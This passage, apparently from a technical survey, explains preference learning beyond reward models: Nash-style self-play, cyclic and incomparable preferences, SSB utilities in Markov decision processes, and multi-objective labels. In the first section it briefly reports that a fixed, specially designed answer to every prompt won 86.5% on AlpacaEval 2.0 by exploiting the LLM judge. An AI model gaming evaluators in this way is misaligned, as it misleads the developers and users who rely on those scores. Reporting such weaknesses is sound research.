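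Direct Nash Optimization, which Corby Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a good test of whether gains come from handling cycles, because its practical version gives each response to a prompt a single rating, and such ratings can't form a cycle. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it independently in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B wrote several responses, GPT-4o added one of its own and rated them all, and Llama learned to prefer the higher-rated ones. Llama's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o still rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

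Part of this gain came from the stronger model's responses. In a separate set of runs, leaving out either these responses or the examples from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also cite two studies that attribute much of the advantage of this kind of training to learning from the model's own recent responses. The size of the gain is uncertain because GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. Other researchers reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a program that gave the same specially designed answer to every prompt.

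Most of Umer and colleagues' lead of almost 15 points came from the second and third pairs of numbers. With one pair instead of three, their method won 44.2%. One pair is enough to represent a cycle, so cycles may not explain the lead. Fresh data can't explain it either, because the Bradley-Terry model they compared against was also trained on fresh responses. Separate rescaling accounted for about 4 points and the monitor for another 4. Without these additions, the bilinear model had done worse than Bradley-Terry after the correction for length.

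A better test would be to train three ordinary reward models on different aspects of quality, rescale their scores separately and add them up. The summed score could not represent cycles but would keep the other advantages. Umer and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their results are stronger evidence for using several measures of quality than for modelling cycles.

### Should a model answer at random?

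Munos and colleagues argue that a random policy can reflect disagreement better than a fixed one. In their example, three groups of people have preferences that together form a cycle over three responses. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a reward model ranks the first response highest, and a language model trained on it gives only that response. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the language model gives only the second. The unbeaten policy barely changes, giving the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first case and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second.

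But this protects minorities only when there is a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the unbeaten policy always gives that one, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. With an exact tie, every policy is unbeaten, including one that always gives the same response. Someone who wants answers to reflect the whole population needs a different goal, such as giving each response in proportion to its support.

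Randomising can also give a user an answer that most raters like less. In the cycle with preferences of 90%, 60% and 60%, the unbeaten policy outputs b one time in six, although nine out of ten raters prefer a. It includes b only because a rival could otherwise win by always outputting c. A user who gets b in answer to a single question may not care that this protects the policy against hypothetical rivals. The protection makes more sense for a developer whose users compare its model with other companies' models, since no competitor could then win more than half of those comparisons.

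Von Neumann winners may need little randomness in practice. Dudík and colleagues computed them for over a million sets of search-ranking methods. Most of the winners used either one method or three, and none used more than five. When a clear winner exists, Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play converges to it quickly.

Sometimes a learner can avoid randomising by identifying which group a user belongs to. If each group has transitive preferences and the cycle arises only from combining the groups, the learner can give each group its favourite response. Dudík and colleagues' version with context allows for this. This approach doesn't help when a single person's preferences are cyclic, or when the learner can't tell the groups apart.

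## What changes when choices unfold over many steps?

A language model that answers one prompt makes a single choice, but a doctor who sets a cancer patient's dose every month makes a series of choices, and each affects the patient's condition when the next is made. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner sees the current state, such as the size of the tumour, and takes an action, such as a dose. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the learner tries to maximise the expected total. The full sequence of states and actions is called a history.

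Adding up rewards allows the learner to work backwards, finding the best action for every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. The reward it has already earned adds the same amount to every continuation, so it can't affect which continuation is best. Every part of an optimal plan is therefore optimal on its own, a result known as Bellman's principle of optimality.

### When working backwards fails

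The principle can fail if people compare only the final results. In 2016, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, gave an example with three dice. Two players each choose one, and the higher number wins:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 |

Die A beats die B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. Suppose that a player first decides whether to throw A and, if not, then chooses between B and C. Working backwards, she would choose B at the second step, because it usually beats C. The first step is then a choice between A and B, so she throws A, which usually beats B. But a rival who throws C will usually beat her. She ruled out C by comparing it only with B and never compared it with A.

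The unbeaten policy is to throw A with probability 3/13 and otherwise throw B with probability 3/10 or C with probability 7/10. The overall probabilities are therefore 3/13 for A, 3/13 for B and 7/13 for C.

Working backwards can also fail when preferences are transitive. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, turn Kahneman and Tversky's gambles into a two-step problem. A person has a 75% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Like most participants in the original experiment, she would take the certain $3,000 if she got that far. But at the start, her plans offer a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, and she prefers the second. Working backwards misses this plan because it includes a choice she would reject on reaching it.

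Gilbert and Spanjaard assume that the decision-maker picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. Gustafsson would object that only the options still available to her should matter. Sticking to a plan is at least easy for a computer program, since its developer can choose the whole policy in advance.

### Comparing whole treatments

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, replaced rewards with comparisons between histories. On their definition, one policy beats another if, when each produces a history at random, the first policy's history is more likely to be the better one. They cite Fishburn for the fact that this relation can have cycles. To choose policies anyway, they took two ideas from Moulin, the Smith set (or top cycle) and the Copeland score. They also extended an argument by Kreweras to show that, under some continuity conditions,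 a random mixture of policies is unbeaten. But their algorithm looks for single policies with high Copeland scores:

1. Create seven policies by randomly varying the best ones so far.
2. Simulate histories with each policy and compare them with the other policies' histories. For each pair, estimate how often the first policy wins, with a margin of error.
3. Stop comparing a pair when the range of likely win rates no longer includes 50%, or when it is already clear whether both policies are among the top three.
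4. Keep the three policies with the highest Copeland scores and repeat.

If there are no exact ties and the algorithm can simulate enough histories, it picks the right three with whatever probability the user requires. Closer contests take more histories, and detecting a win rate of 55% takes about four times as many as detecting one of 60%. Every policy in the Smith set beats every policy outside it and so has a higher Copeland score than any of them. If the Smith set has at most three members, the top three therefore include all of them. If it has more, the top three all belong to it.

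This guarantee applies to a single round of selection and does not ensure that repeated rounds lead to a good policy. It was also weak in the main experiment, where Busa-Fekete and colleagues accepted a 20% chance of error and allowed at most 100 histories per policy. With these settings, one policy has to win roughly 70% of its comparisons with another before the algorithm decides between them.

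That experiment simulated six months of cancer treatment. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the treatment more toxic, and both the tumour and the toxicity increase the risk of death. Earlier researchers had used a reward of −60 for death, 15 for eliminating the tumour, and 5 or −5 for changes in tumour size and toxicity. These numbers are fairly arbitrary, so the new method compared histories directly. Survival is always better than death. If the patient survives in both histories, one is better if it has a lower peak toxicity and a smaller final tumour. (Where neither history is better, the algorithm gives each half a win.)

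Each method learned from up to 10,000 simulated treatments and was tested on 300 virtual patients, and the whole process was repeated 100 times. With fewer than 4,000 training treatments, methods that learned from preferences kept more patients alive than those that learned from rewards. In a second version with a lower risk of death, the preference-based methods had the highest survival rates of any method, but their total reward was only about as high as that of constant or random doses.

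The experiment shows that this particular reward was a poor guide to survival. It does not establish that the reward could not express the real objective, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest. A larger penalty for death might have worked as well as the preferences, which put survival first by definition.

### Mixing policies

*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applies Fishburn's SSB utility to Markov decision processes. Each policy produces a lottery over final states, and the margin between two policies is the SSB margin between their lotteries. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of policies is unbeaten. The learner draws one policy from the mixture at the start and follows it to the end.

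The 2015 method finds this mixture using the fact that working backwards still finds the best reply to a fixed rival. Suppose the rival always throws die A. Rolling a 2 then wins with probability 1/6 and loses with probability 5/6, for an average margin of −2/3. Rolling a 5 always wins, so its margin is 1. Die C yields each number half the time, so its average margin is 1/6. Because the rival is fixed, each final state has a single average margin, which works like an ordinary reward. The method solves the game for a few policies, adds the best reply against that solution to the set of policies, and repeats until no reply does better.

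This method requires known transition probabilities and may have to store many policies. The 2016 algorithm, SSB Q-learning, avoids both problems. It records how often it has reached each final state and uses this record as the rival. It learns a best reply by trial and error, estimating how much future reward each action leads to. The record changes more slowly than these estimates, so they have time to adjust.

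Gilbert and colleagues prove that the record approaches the results of an unbeaten mixture, apart from a small error caused by exploration. Only the average settles, as with self-play. In the dice problem, the learner kept changing which die it favoured while the overall frequencies moved towards 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13.

They also tested the algorithm on a simulated car race, where driving faster increases the risk of running off the track. Any finish is better than elimination, and a faster finish is better than a slower one. They compared it with three ordinary learners that lost one point per unit of time and had different penalties for elimination:

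| Learner | Eliminated | Average finishing time | SSB learner wins | SSB learner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB | 41% | 5.29 | | |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

The SSB learner clearly beat the two more cautious drivers but only matched the one whose penalty was 10. Its main advantage is that nobody had to find the right penalty.

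Allowing randomisation can also make a problem easier to solve. Gilbert and Spanjaard show that linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, can find an unbeaten randomised plan for a decision tree in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. Without randomisation, finding the plan with the smallest worst-case loss to any other plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

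### Optimal policies without rewards

Working backwards is sometimes possible without rewards. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study direct preference processes, in which the goal is a preference relation between lotteries over whole histories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better lottery.

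Complete and transitive preferences don't guarantee that such a policy exists. The person offered $3,000 or a gamble on $4,000 has none, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best once she reaches the choice. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that adding one condition, consistency, is enough. Consistency is a weaker form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under it, mixing two lotteries with the same third one may turn a strict preference into a tie, but may not reverse a preference or break a tie. With consistency, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, and the learner can find it by working backwards.

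The result holds without full independence or continuity, so some goals have optimal policies even though no reward function expresses them. For example, a doctor might always maximise the chance of survival and consider comfort only to break ties. If a reward function gave comfort any weight, maximising it would sometimes mean accepting a slightly lower chance of survival for a large gain in comfort.

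However, in any one problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, a reward that puts enough weight on survival leads to an optimal policy for this doctor. The reward's only failure is that it doesn't describe all the doctor's preferences between lotteries. The theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it doesn't cover cycles or incomparable histories.

### Markov decision contests

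*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) allows cyclic preferences. Its Markov decision contest replaces the reward function with a preference margin M, which compares an action in one state with an action in another. If M is always the difference between two rewards, the contest is an ordinary Markov decision process.

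The process runs forever, and what counts is how a policy divides its time. Let x_π(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which policy π is in state s and takes action a. Then π is optimal if, for every rival policy ρ,

Σ x_π(s, a) x_ρ(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′)) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers every pair of state-action combinations. In other words, if we pick a random moment from a long run of each policy and compare the two, the average margin doesn't favour the rival. An optimal policy is therefore like a maximal lottery over states and actions, except that it can use only the shares that some policy can produce.

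For example, suppose a walking robot can be tall, fast or stable, where tall beats fast, fast beats stable and stable beats tall by equal margins. If it can divide its time freely, the optimal policy spends a third of the time in each. The robot can mix within a single run, so it doesn't have to draw one policy at the start and stick to it, as it would with Gilbert and colleagues' mixtures.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on earlier steps. A stationary policy can match the long-run share of steps that any policy with memory spends taking each action in each state. For example, if a robot is in a doorway for 20% of its steps and turns left there in 15% of all steps, a stationary policy can match this by turning left in the doorway with probability 3/4. Unlike in ordinary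 reward problems, the optimal stationary policy may have to randomise.

The contest can also be solved exactly with a fairly small linear program. Simple equations describe the possible long-run shares, since the share of time a policy spends in each state must equal the share of steps that lead into it. Finding the toughest rival to a given policy is an ordinary reward problem. Combining these facts gives a linear program with |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 20 states and four actions, that is 101 variables and 181 constraints, whereas the standard method for such games lists all 4²⁰ policies that don't randomise, which is more than a trillion. Supplying the margins may be harder, because the 80 state-action combinations form 3,160 pairs, while a reward function needs only 80 numbers.

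### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration, which resembles self-play for single responses. It starts with a policy that chooses every action equally often and then repeats three steps:

1. Work out the current policy's long-run shares.
2. Give every action in every state a reward equal to its average margin against those shares, and add up the rewards that the policy can expect after taking that action.
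3. Update each action's probability with the exponential formula from self-play, using this expected total in place of the win rate.

At the end, it averages the shares over all rounds and returns the stationary policy that produces this average. After K rounds, with a suitable step size, the toughest rival's average margin over this policy is at most

4M_max τ √(log|A| / K),

where M_max is the largest possible margin and τ reflects how long the influence of the starting state lasts. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. If M_max is 1, τ is 10 and there are four actions, guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.1 takes about 220,000 rounds.

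This average doesn't require storing every version, unlike the average of many language models. In large problems, a neural network can learn it by imitating actions from all the rounds. However, the deep-learning version skips this step by default and returns the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### What the contest leaves out

The theorems assume that, under any stationary policy that doesn't randomise, the learner ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. This excludes a treatment that can end in either permanent recovery or death. The convergence proof also requires that the learner not cycle through the states with a fixed period. Both conditions hold if we add a small chance, in every state, of returning to the start, for example with a new patient.

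Because the criterion averages over an infinite run, anything that happens for only a limited time does not affect the average. Colaço Carr's master's thesis covers a version that gives more weight to earlier steps and can also represent problems with a fixed end.

A more basic restriction is that the margins compare single steps. Two policies with the same long-run shares always tie, even if one makes a robot change its gait at every step and the other only once an hour. The cancer experiment ranked treatments partly by their peak toxicity, which can't be determined from the current state alone. The designer could add the highest toxicity so far to the state, but that would make the problem larger. The proof that memory is unnecessary therefore doesn't apply to every preference between whole histories.

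### Thirteen simulated tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions of their algorithm on 13 control tasks with simulated robots, running each ten times. HPI is the basic version, and HPI-Clip limits how much the policy can change in one update. The rival was SPPO, the practical self-play algorithm by Swamy and colleagues. They measured how quickly each algorithm learned and report that, in 12 of the 13 tasks, HPI's 95% confidence interval "exceeds or overlaps" SPPO's. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because two equally good algorithms would also have overlapping intervals on most tasks. Their appendix gives a more useful count for the 11 tasks with ordinary rewards and the two with cyclic preferences:

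| | Ordinary: clearly better than SPPO | Ordinary: clearly worse | Ordinary: unclear | Cyclic: clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPI | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| HPI-Clip | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 2 |

The new algorithms were clearly better on eight or nine of the 13 tasks. The results were similar when the algorithms learned the preferences from 100,000 simulated comparisons.

The 11 ordinary tasks can't show whether an algorithm handles cycles, because their margins are differences between rewards. HPI's advantage in those tasks probably comes from more detailed feedback. HPI gets a margin for every step, while SPPO gets feedback only at the end of a run of up to 2,048 steps, on how well the whole run compared with others. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the feedback over longer stretches, performance fell in most of the tasks. This supports using step-by-step comparisons in long tasks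 when available, but a person who can judge only whole runs can't provide them.

The two cyclic tasks are more relevant. They used the walking robot and a robot arm whose best policy moves its tip in a circle. To measure how far each policy was from optimal, the researchers trained a rival to beat it. A poorly trained rival would make a policy look better than it was, so they also checked the robots' behaviour. As the measured gap shrank, the arm drew a larger circle and the walker divided its time more evenly. But SPPO can also represent cycles, so these tests compare two ways of learning cyclic preferences and don't show how much a learner would lose by using a single reward instead.

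## How can a learner use the answer that neither option is better?

In the simulated cancer trial, one treatment could leave a smaller tumour while the other was less toxic, so that neither was better. The algorithm gave each half a win, as if they had been equally good. But a person who answers "neither" may mean any of four things:

- **A tie.** The options are equally good.
- **A difference too small to notice.** One option is slightly better, but the person can't tell.
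- **Ignorance.** The person lacks information or doesn't understand the question.
- **Incomparability.** The person knows what both options are like, but each is better in a way that matters.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues report that developers usually split answers of indifference equally between the two options and discard answers of incomparability. If raters have only one button for "neither", developers treat all four cases the same way.

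### What a 50% label does to the scores

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) sets out the usual loss for split answers. If μ is the share of the answer that goes to x, the pair adds

−μ log P(x over y) − (1 − μ) log P(y over x)

to the loss. When μ is ½, this is smallest if x and y have equal scores.

The would-be lawyer can't rank law at $90,000 against music, so splitting her answer between them gives them equal scores. Suppose she picks law at $91,000 over law at $90,000 nine times out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the better-paid law job 2.2 higher than the other, and therefore 2.2 higher than music, so it predicts that she would choose it over music 90% of the time. That is reasonable if her first answer meant a tie, but if it meant incomparability, she will still say "neither".

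Asking her about the new pair and splitting that answer too doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are 0.58 for law at $91,000, 0 for music and −0.58 for law at $90,000:

| Pair | Recorded answers | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Law at $91,000 over law at $90,000 | 90% | 76% |
| Law at $91,000 over music | 50% | 64% |
| Music over law at $90,000 | 50% | 64% |

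The model is wrong about all three pairs, and a learner that maximises the score always chooses the law job at $91,000 for her. If the learner instead discarded her undecided answers, no data would connect music with the law jobs, so music's score would be arbitrary.

Differences too small to notice cause the opposite error. If she can't notice a pay cut of $100, ten split answers give the same score to eleven jobs whose salaries span $1,000, a difference she would notice.

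Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate probability for ties or unnoticeable differences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that such a model improves learned rewards, but its experiments used no human data with labelled ties.

People often say that neither option is better when they are allowed to. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that 30–40% of comparisons ended in a draw in three datasets of users' judgments between chatbots' answers. Ignoring draws when updating the chatbots' ratings made predictions of results 1–3% more accurate. Draws were about a third more likely for very easy or highly objective questions, which suggests that many occurred because both answers were satisfactory and few because of conflicting values.

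Language models acting as judges rarely answer that neither option is better. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties. Developers who replace human raters with such a judge would lose most of the information that ties provide.

### A partial order over histories

A 2012 framework for preference-based reinforcement learning allows for incomparable histories. It assumes only a partial order, in which "at least as good as" is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. One policy is then at least as good as another if, for every history h, the first is at least as likely to produce a history at least as good as h.

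For example, suppose three treatment policies have these results:

| | Cured and well | Cured but ill | Tumour remains, feels well | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Policy 2 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy 3 | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The two middle outcomes are incomparable, but both are better than death and worse than being cured and well. Policy 1 beats policy 2 because it has a higher chance of "cured and well" (40% against 30%), of "cured but ill" or better (70% against 60%), and of "feels well" or better (60% against 50%). Policies 1 and 3 are incomparable because policy 1 is more likely to cure the patient, but policy 3 is more likely to achieve "feels well" or better (80% against 60%). The learner should therefore discard policy 2 and keep the other two.

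In practice, the 2012 researchers used a simpler test. For each pair of doses, they simulated ten pairs of histories and recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. A pair of histories that could not be compared counted for neither dose. Among 200 virtual patients, the death rate was lower under the learned policy than under constant or random doses.

Most later methods prefer the policy that is more likely to produce the better history. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) points out that this treats incomparable histories as equivalent, and calls it a minor issue. But if one policy wins 2% of comparisons and loses 1%, and the histories are incomparable in the other 97%, such a method prefers that policy based on only 3% of the comparisons.

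### Four labels instead of two

Drago and colleagues let the rater choose between four labels: the first history is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They assume that the rater has a separate utility for each of d objectives, such as speed and safety, and that incomparability comes from conflict between them. The probability of each label depends only on the differences in utility between the two histories. They require that:

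- If one history is better on every objective by an ever larger amount, the most likely label is that it is better.
- If the differences shrink to zero, the most likely label is "indifferent".
- If one history is better on some objectives and worse on others, by ever larger equal amounts, the most likely label is "incomparable".

These modest requirements make learning harder. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed label. In the Bradley-Terry model, this loss is a convex function of the difference in utility, so it has no local minimum above its lowest point where a learner could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for all four labels.

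Suppose such a model existed. With two objectives, let the differences run from (−x, x) through zero to (x, −x), so the histories conflict everywhere except at zero.

1. Far out in both directions, "incomparable" is the most likely of the four labels, so its probability stays above ¼ and its loss stays finite. But once a convex function starts to rise along a line, it rises without limit. The loss must therefore be flat, and "incomparable" has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
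2. At zero, "indifferent" is more likely than p, so p is less than ½. Far out, "indifferent" is less likely than p. Its loss therefore rises in both directions, and by convexity it rises without limit, so its probability falls to zero.
3. The two preference labels then share the remaining 1 − p. Each must be less likely than p, and since p is less than ½, neither can fall to zero. Their losses stay finite in both directions, so they must be flat too.
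4. If three labels have constant probabilities, so does the fourth. But "indifferent" is likely at zero and vanishes far out, which is a contradiction.

### Bradley-Terry with several objectives

Drago and colleagues' own model gives each label a score. Let S be the sum of the differences, and D their spread, which is the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from the average. The scores are:

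- first better: S/2
- second better: −S/2
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: γD + β

Each label's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The parameters α and β describe how readily the rater uses the last two labels, and γ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict. With one objective and only the two preference labels, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

We can apply it to the would-be lawyer's scales for security and creative work, with the values that Drago and colleagues gave their simulated rater (α = 1, β = 0, γ = ½):

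| Pair | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law at $91,000 and law at $90,000 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Law at $90,000 and music | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Law at $91,000 and music | 4% | less than 1% | 4% | 92% |

The pay rise barely changes how law compares with music, as the small-improvement argument requires. But the odds between the two preference labels depend only on S, so the model predicts her occasional preferences by adding up the objectives at a fixed exchange rate. She might not accept that assumption, because someone who finds careers incomparable may have no such rate.

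The spread also measures conflict imperfectly, because it is large whenever the differences are uneven, even if none is negative. If γ is 1 and one history is better by 10 on the first objective and equal on the second, "incomparable" scores 7.1 and "first better" only 5. A smaller γ fixes this for two or three objectives, but with four or more, no value of γ both avoids the problem and meets the original requirements.

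### What the labels can reveal

If utilities are weighted sums of known features and the learner finds the global minimum of the loss, the error in the predicted label probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most proportional to 1/√N after N comparisons. If the learner stops at a higher local minimum, the bound has an extra term that is proportional to the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the global minimum by solving a limited number of convex problems. They leave the case of three objectives open.

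Perfect predictions of the labels determine the sum of the objectives, up to a constant, but they don't fully determine the individual rewards. With two objectives, the learner can also recover each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of rewards produce the same labels. Drago and colleagues illustrate this on a five-by-five grid, with 5,000 comparisons from a simulated rater that followed their model exactly. They did not test the method on people. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, the learner recovered both well. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two learned rewards.

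This affects which policies the learner can safely recommend. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three objectives, a policy that is best for learned weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is certain to be undominated. A policy that is best for learned weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 might be dominated, but no other policy can improve all three objectives by more than about 12% of the largest objective's range.

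The developer must also know the number of objectives in advance. Bianconi explains in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* that finding the smallest number that reproduces a given partial order is computationally hard. However, this number is at most the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable options, which is easy to compute.

### Offering a set of policies

Once a learner has several rewards, it can present all the undominated policies and leave the choice to the user. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes researchers who did this for the allocation of donated livers. They simulated hundreds of rules, showed which were undominated on measures such as deaths and regional inequality, and left the decision to policymakers.

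The set of undominated policies can be enormous. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 decisions in a row, each between saving minutes and saving the same number of pounds. If the stakes start at 1 and double each time, there are more than a million policies, and none dominates another. An approximate set can be far smaller. If the user accepts a policy whenever raising both its savings by 10% would at least match the alternative on both minutes and pounds, about ten policies are enough.

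A user given a set of undominated options still has to understand them and choose between them, and the set gives little guidance. Wang points out that undominated options may be equally good, incomparable or clearly unequal. For example, the fastest route is undominated even if it saves only one second at a high risk of a crash.

### Choosing cautiously

A learner can instead choose the option with the highest worst-case score across the plausible rewards. For the would-be lawyer, that is school teaching, which scores 6 on both scales, while law at $91,000 scores only 5 for creative work and music only 4 for security. She doesn't have to make the final choice, but she may not like the result, because she would rather toss a coin between law and music than teach.

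This method also requires a common unit for the scales. If we double every score for creative work, the cautious choice becomes law at $91,000, even though her preferences haven't changed. She could avoid this by setting a minimum for each scale, such as 5 for security and 5 for creative work. Law at $91,000 and teaching both meet these minimums, so she would still need a way to choose between them. Higher minimums might rule out every option.

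Some evidence suggests that caution helps when rewards are uncertain. In the jailbreak experiment, judging responses by the low end of their estimated scores nearly halved how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer.

### Asking for more information

More information can resolve ignorance, but someone who already knows what both careers involve may repeat that neither is better. The learner can then ask about the objectives. Drago and colleagues describe methods that collect a separate comparison for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which multiplies the number of questions. In another method, the rater sees a set of weights and says which history is better under them. This provides the information that the four labels can't, but people must apply numerical weights to whole histories.

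A person's wish to postpone a choice doesn't by itself show whether they find the options incomparable or nearly tied. Drago and colleagues cite one experiment in which people postponed choices more often when the options conflicted, and another in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive.

Forcing people to answer can make a learner less willing to ask them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider an assistant that can act, leave the decision to a human or do nothing. If the human is rational, the assistant always does well to leave the decision to her. But if she is forced to choose between incomparable options, she may choose differently on different days and so appear irrational.

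Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 on average. Asking a person who never makes mistakes is worth 8, because she stops the action when it is bad. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 10e, so the assistant should act without asking when e is above 20%. An assistant that has seen her reverse half her forced choices may estimate e at 50%, even if she would judge this action perfectly. Letting her say "incomparable" avoids the forced choices that led to this overestimate.

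### Falling back on a default

Some systems can't wait for an answer. A self-driving car, for example, has to pick a path at every moment. According to Wang, engineers usually make it minimise a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. They tune the weights in test scenarios, and Wang says nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. This default needs no input from the passenger, but it also settles the trade-off without consulting anyone the car puts at risk.

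Picking at random avoids fixed weights and suits small choices. Wang thinks it is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If a learner can't distinguish these cases, the user needs to specify in advance which decisions it may make without asking.
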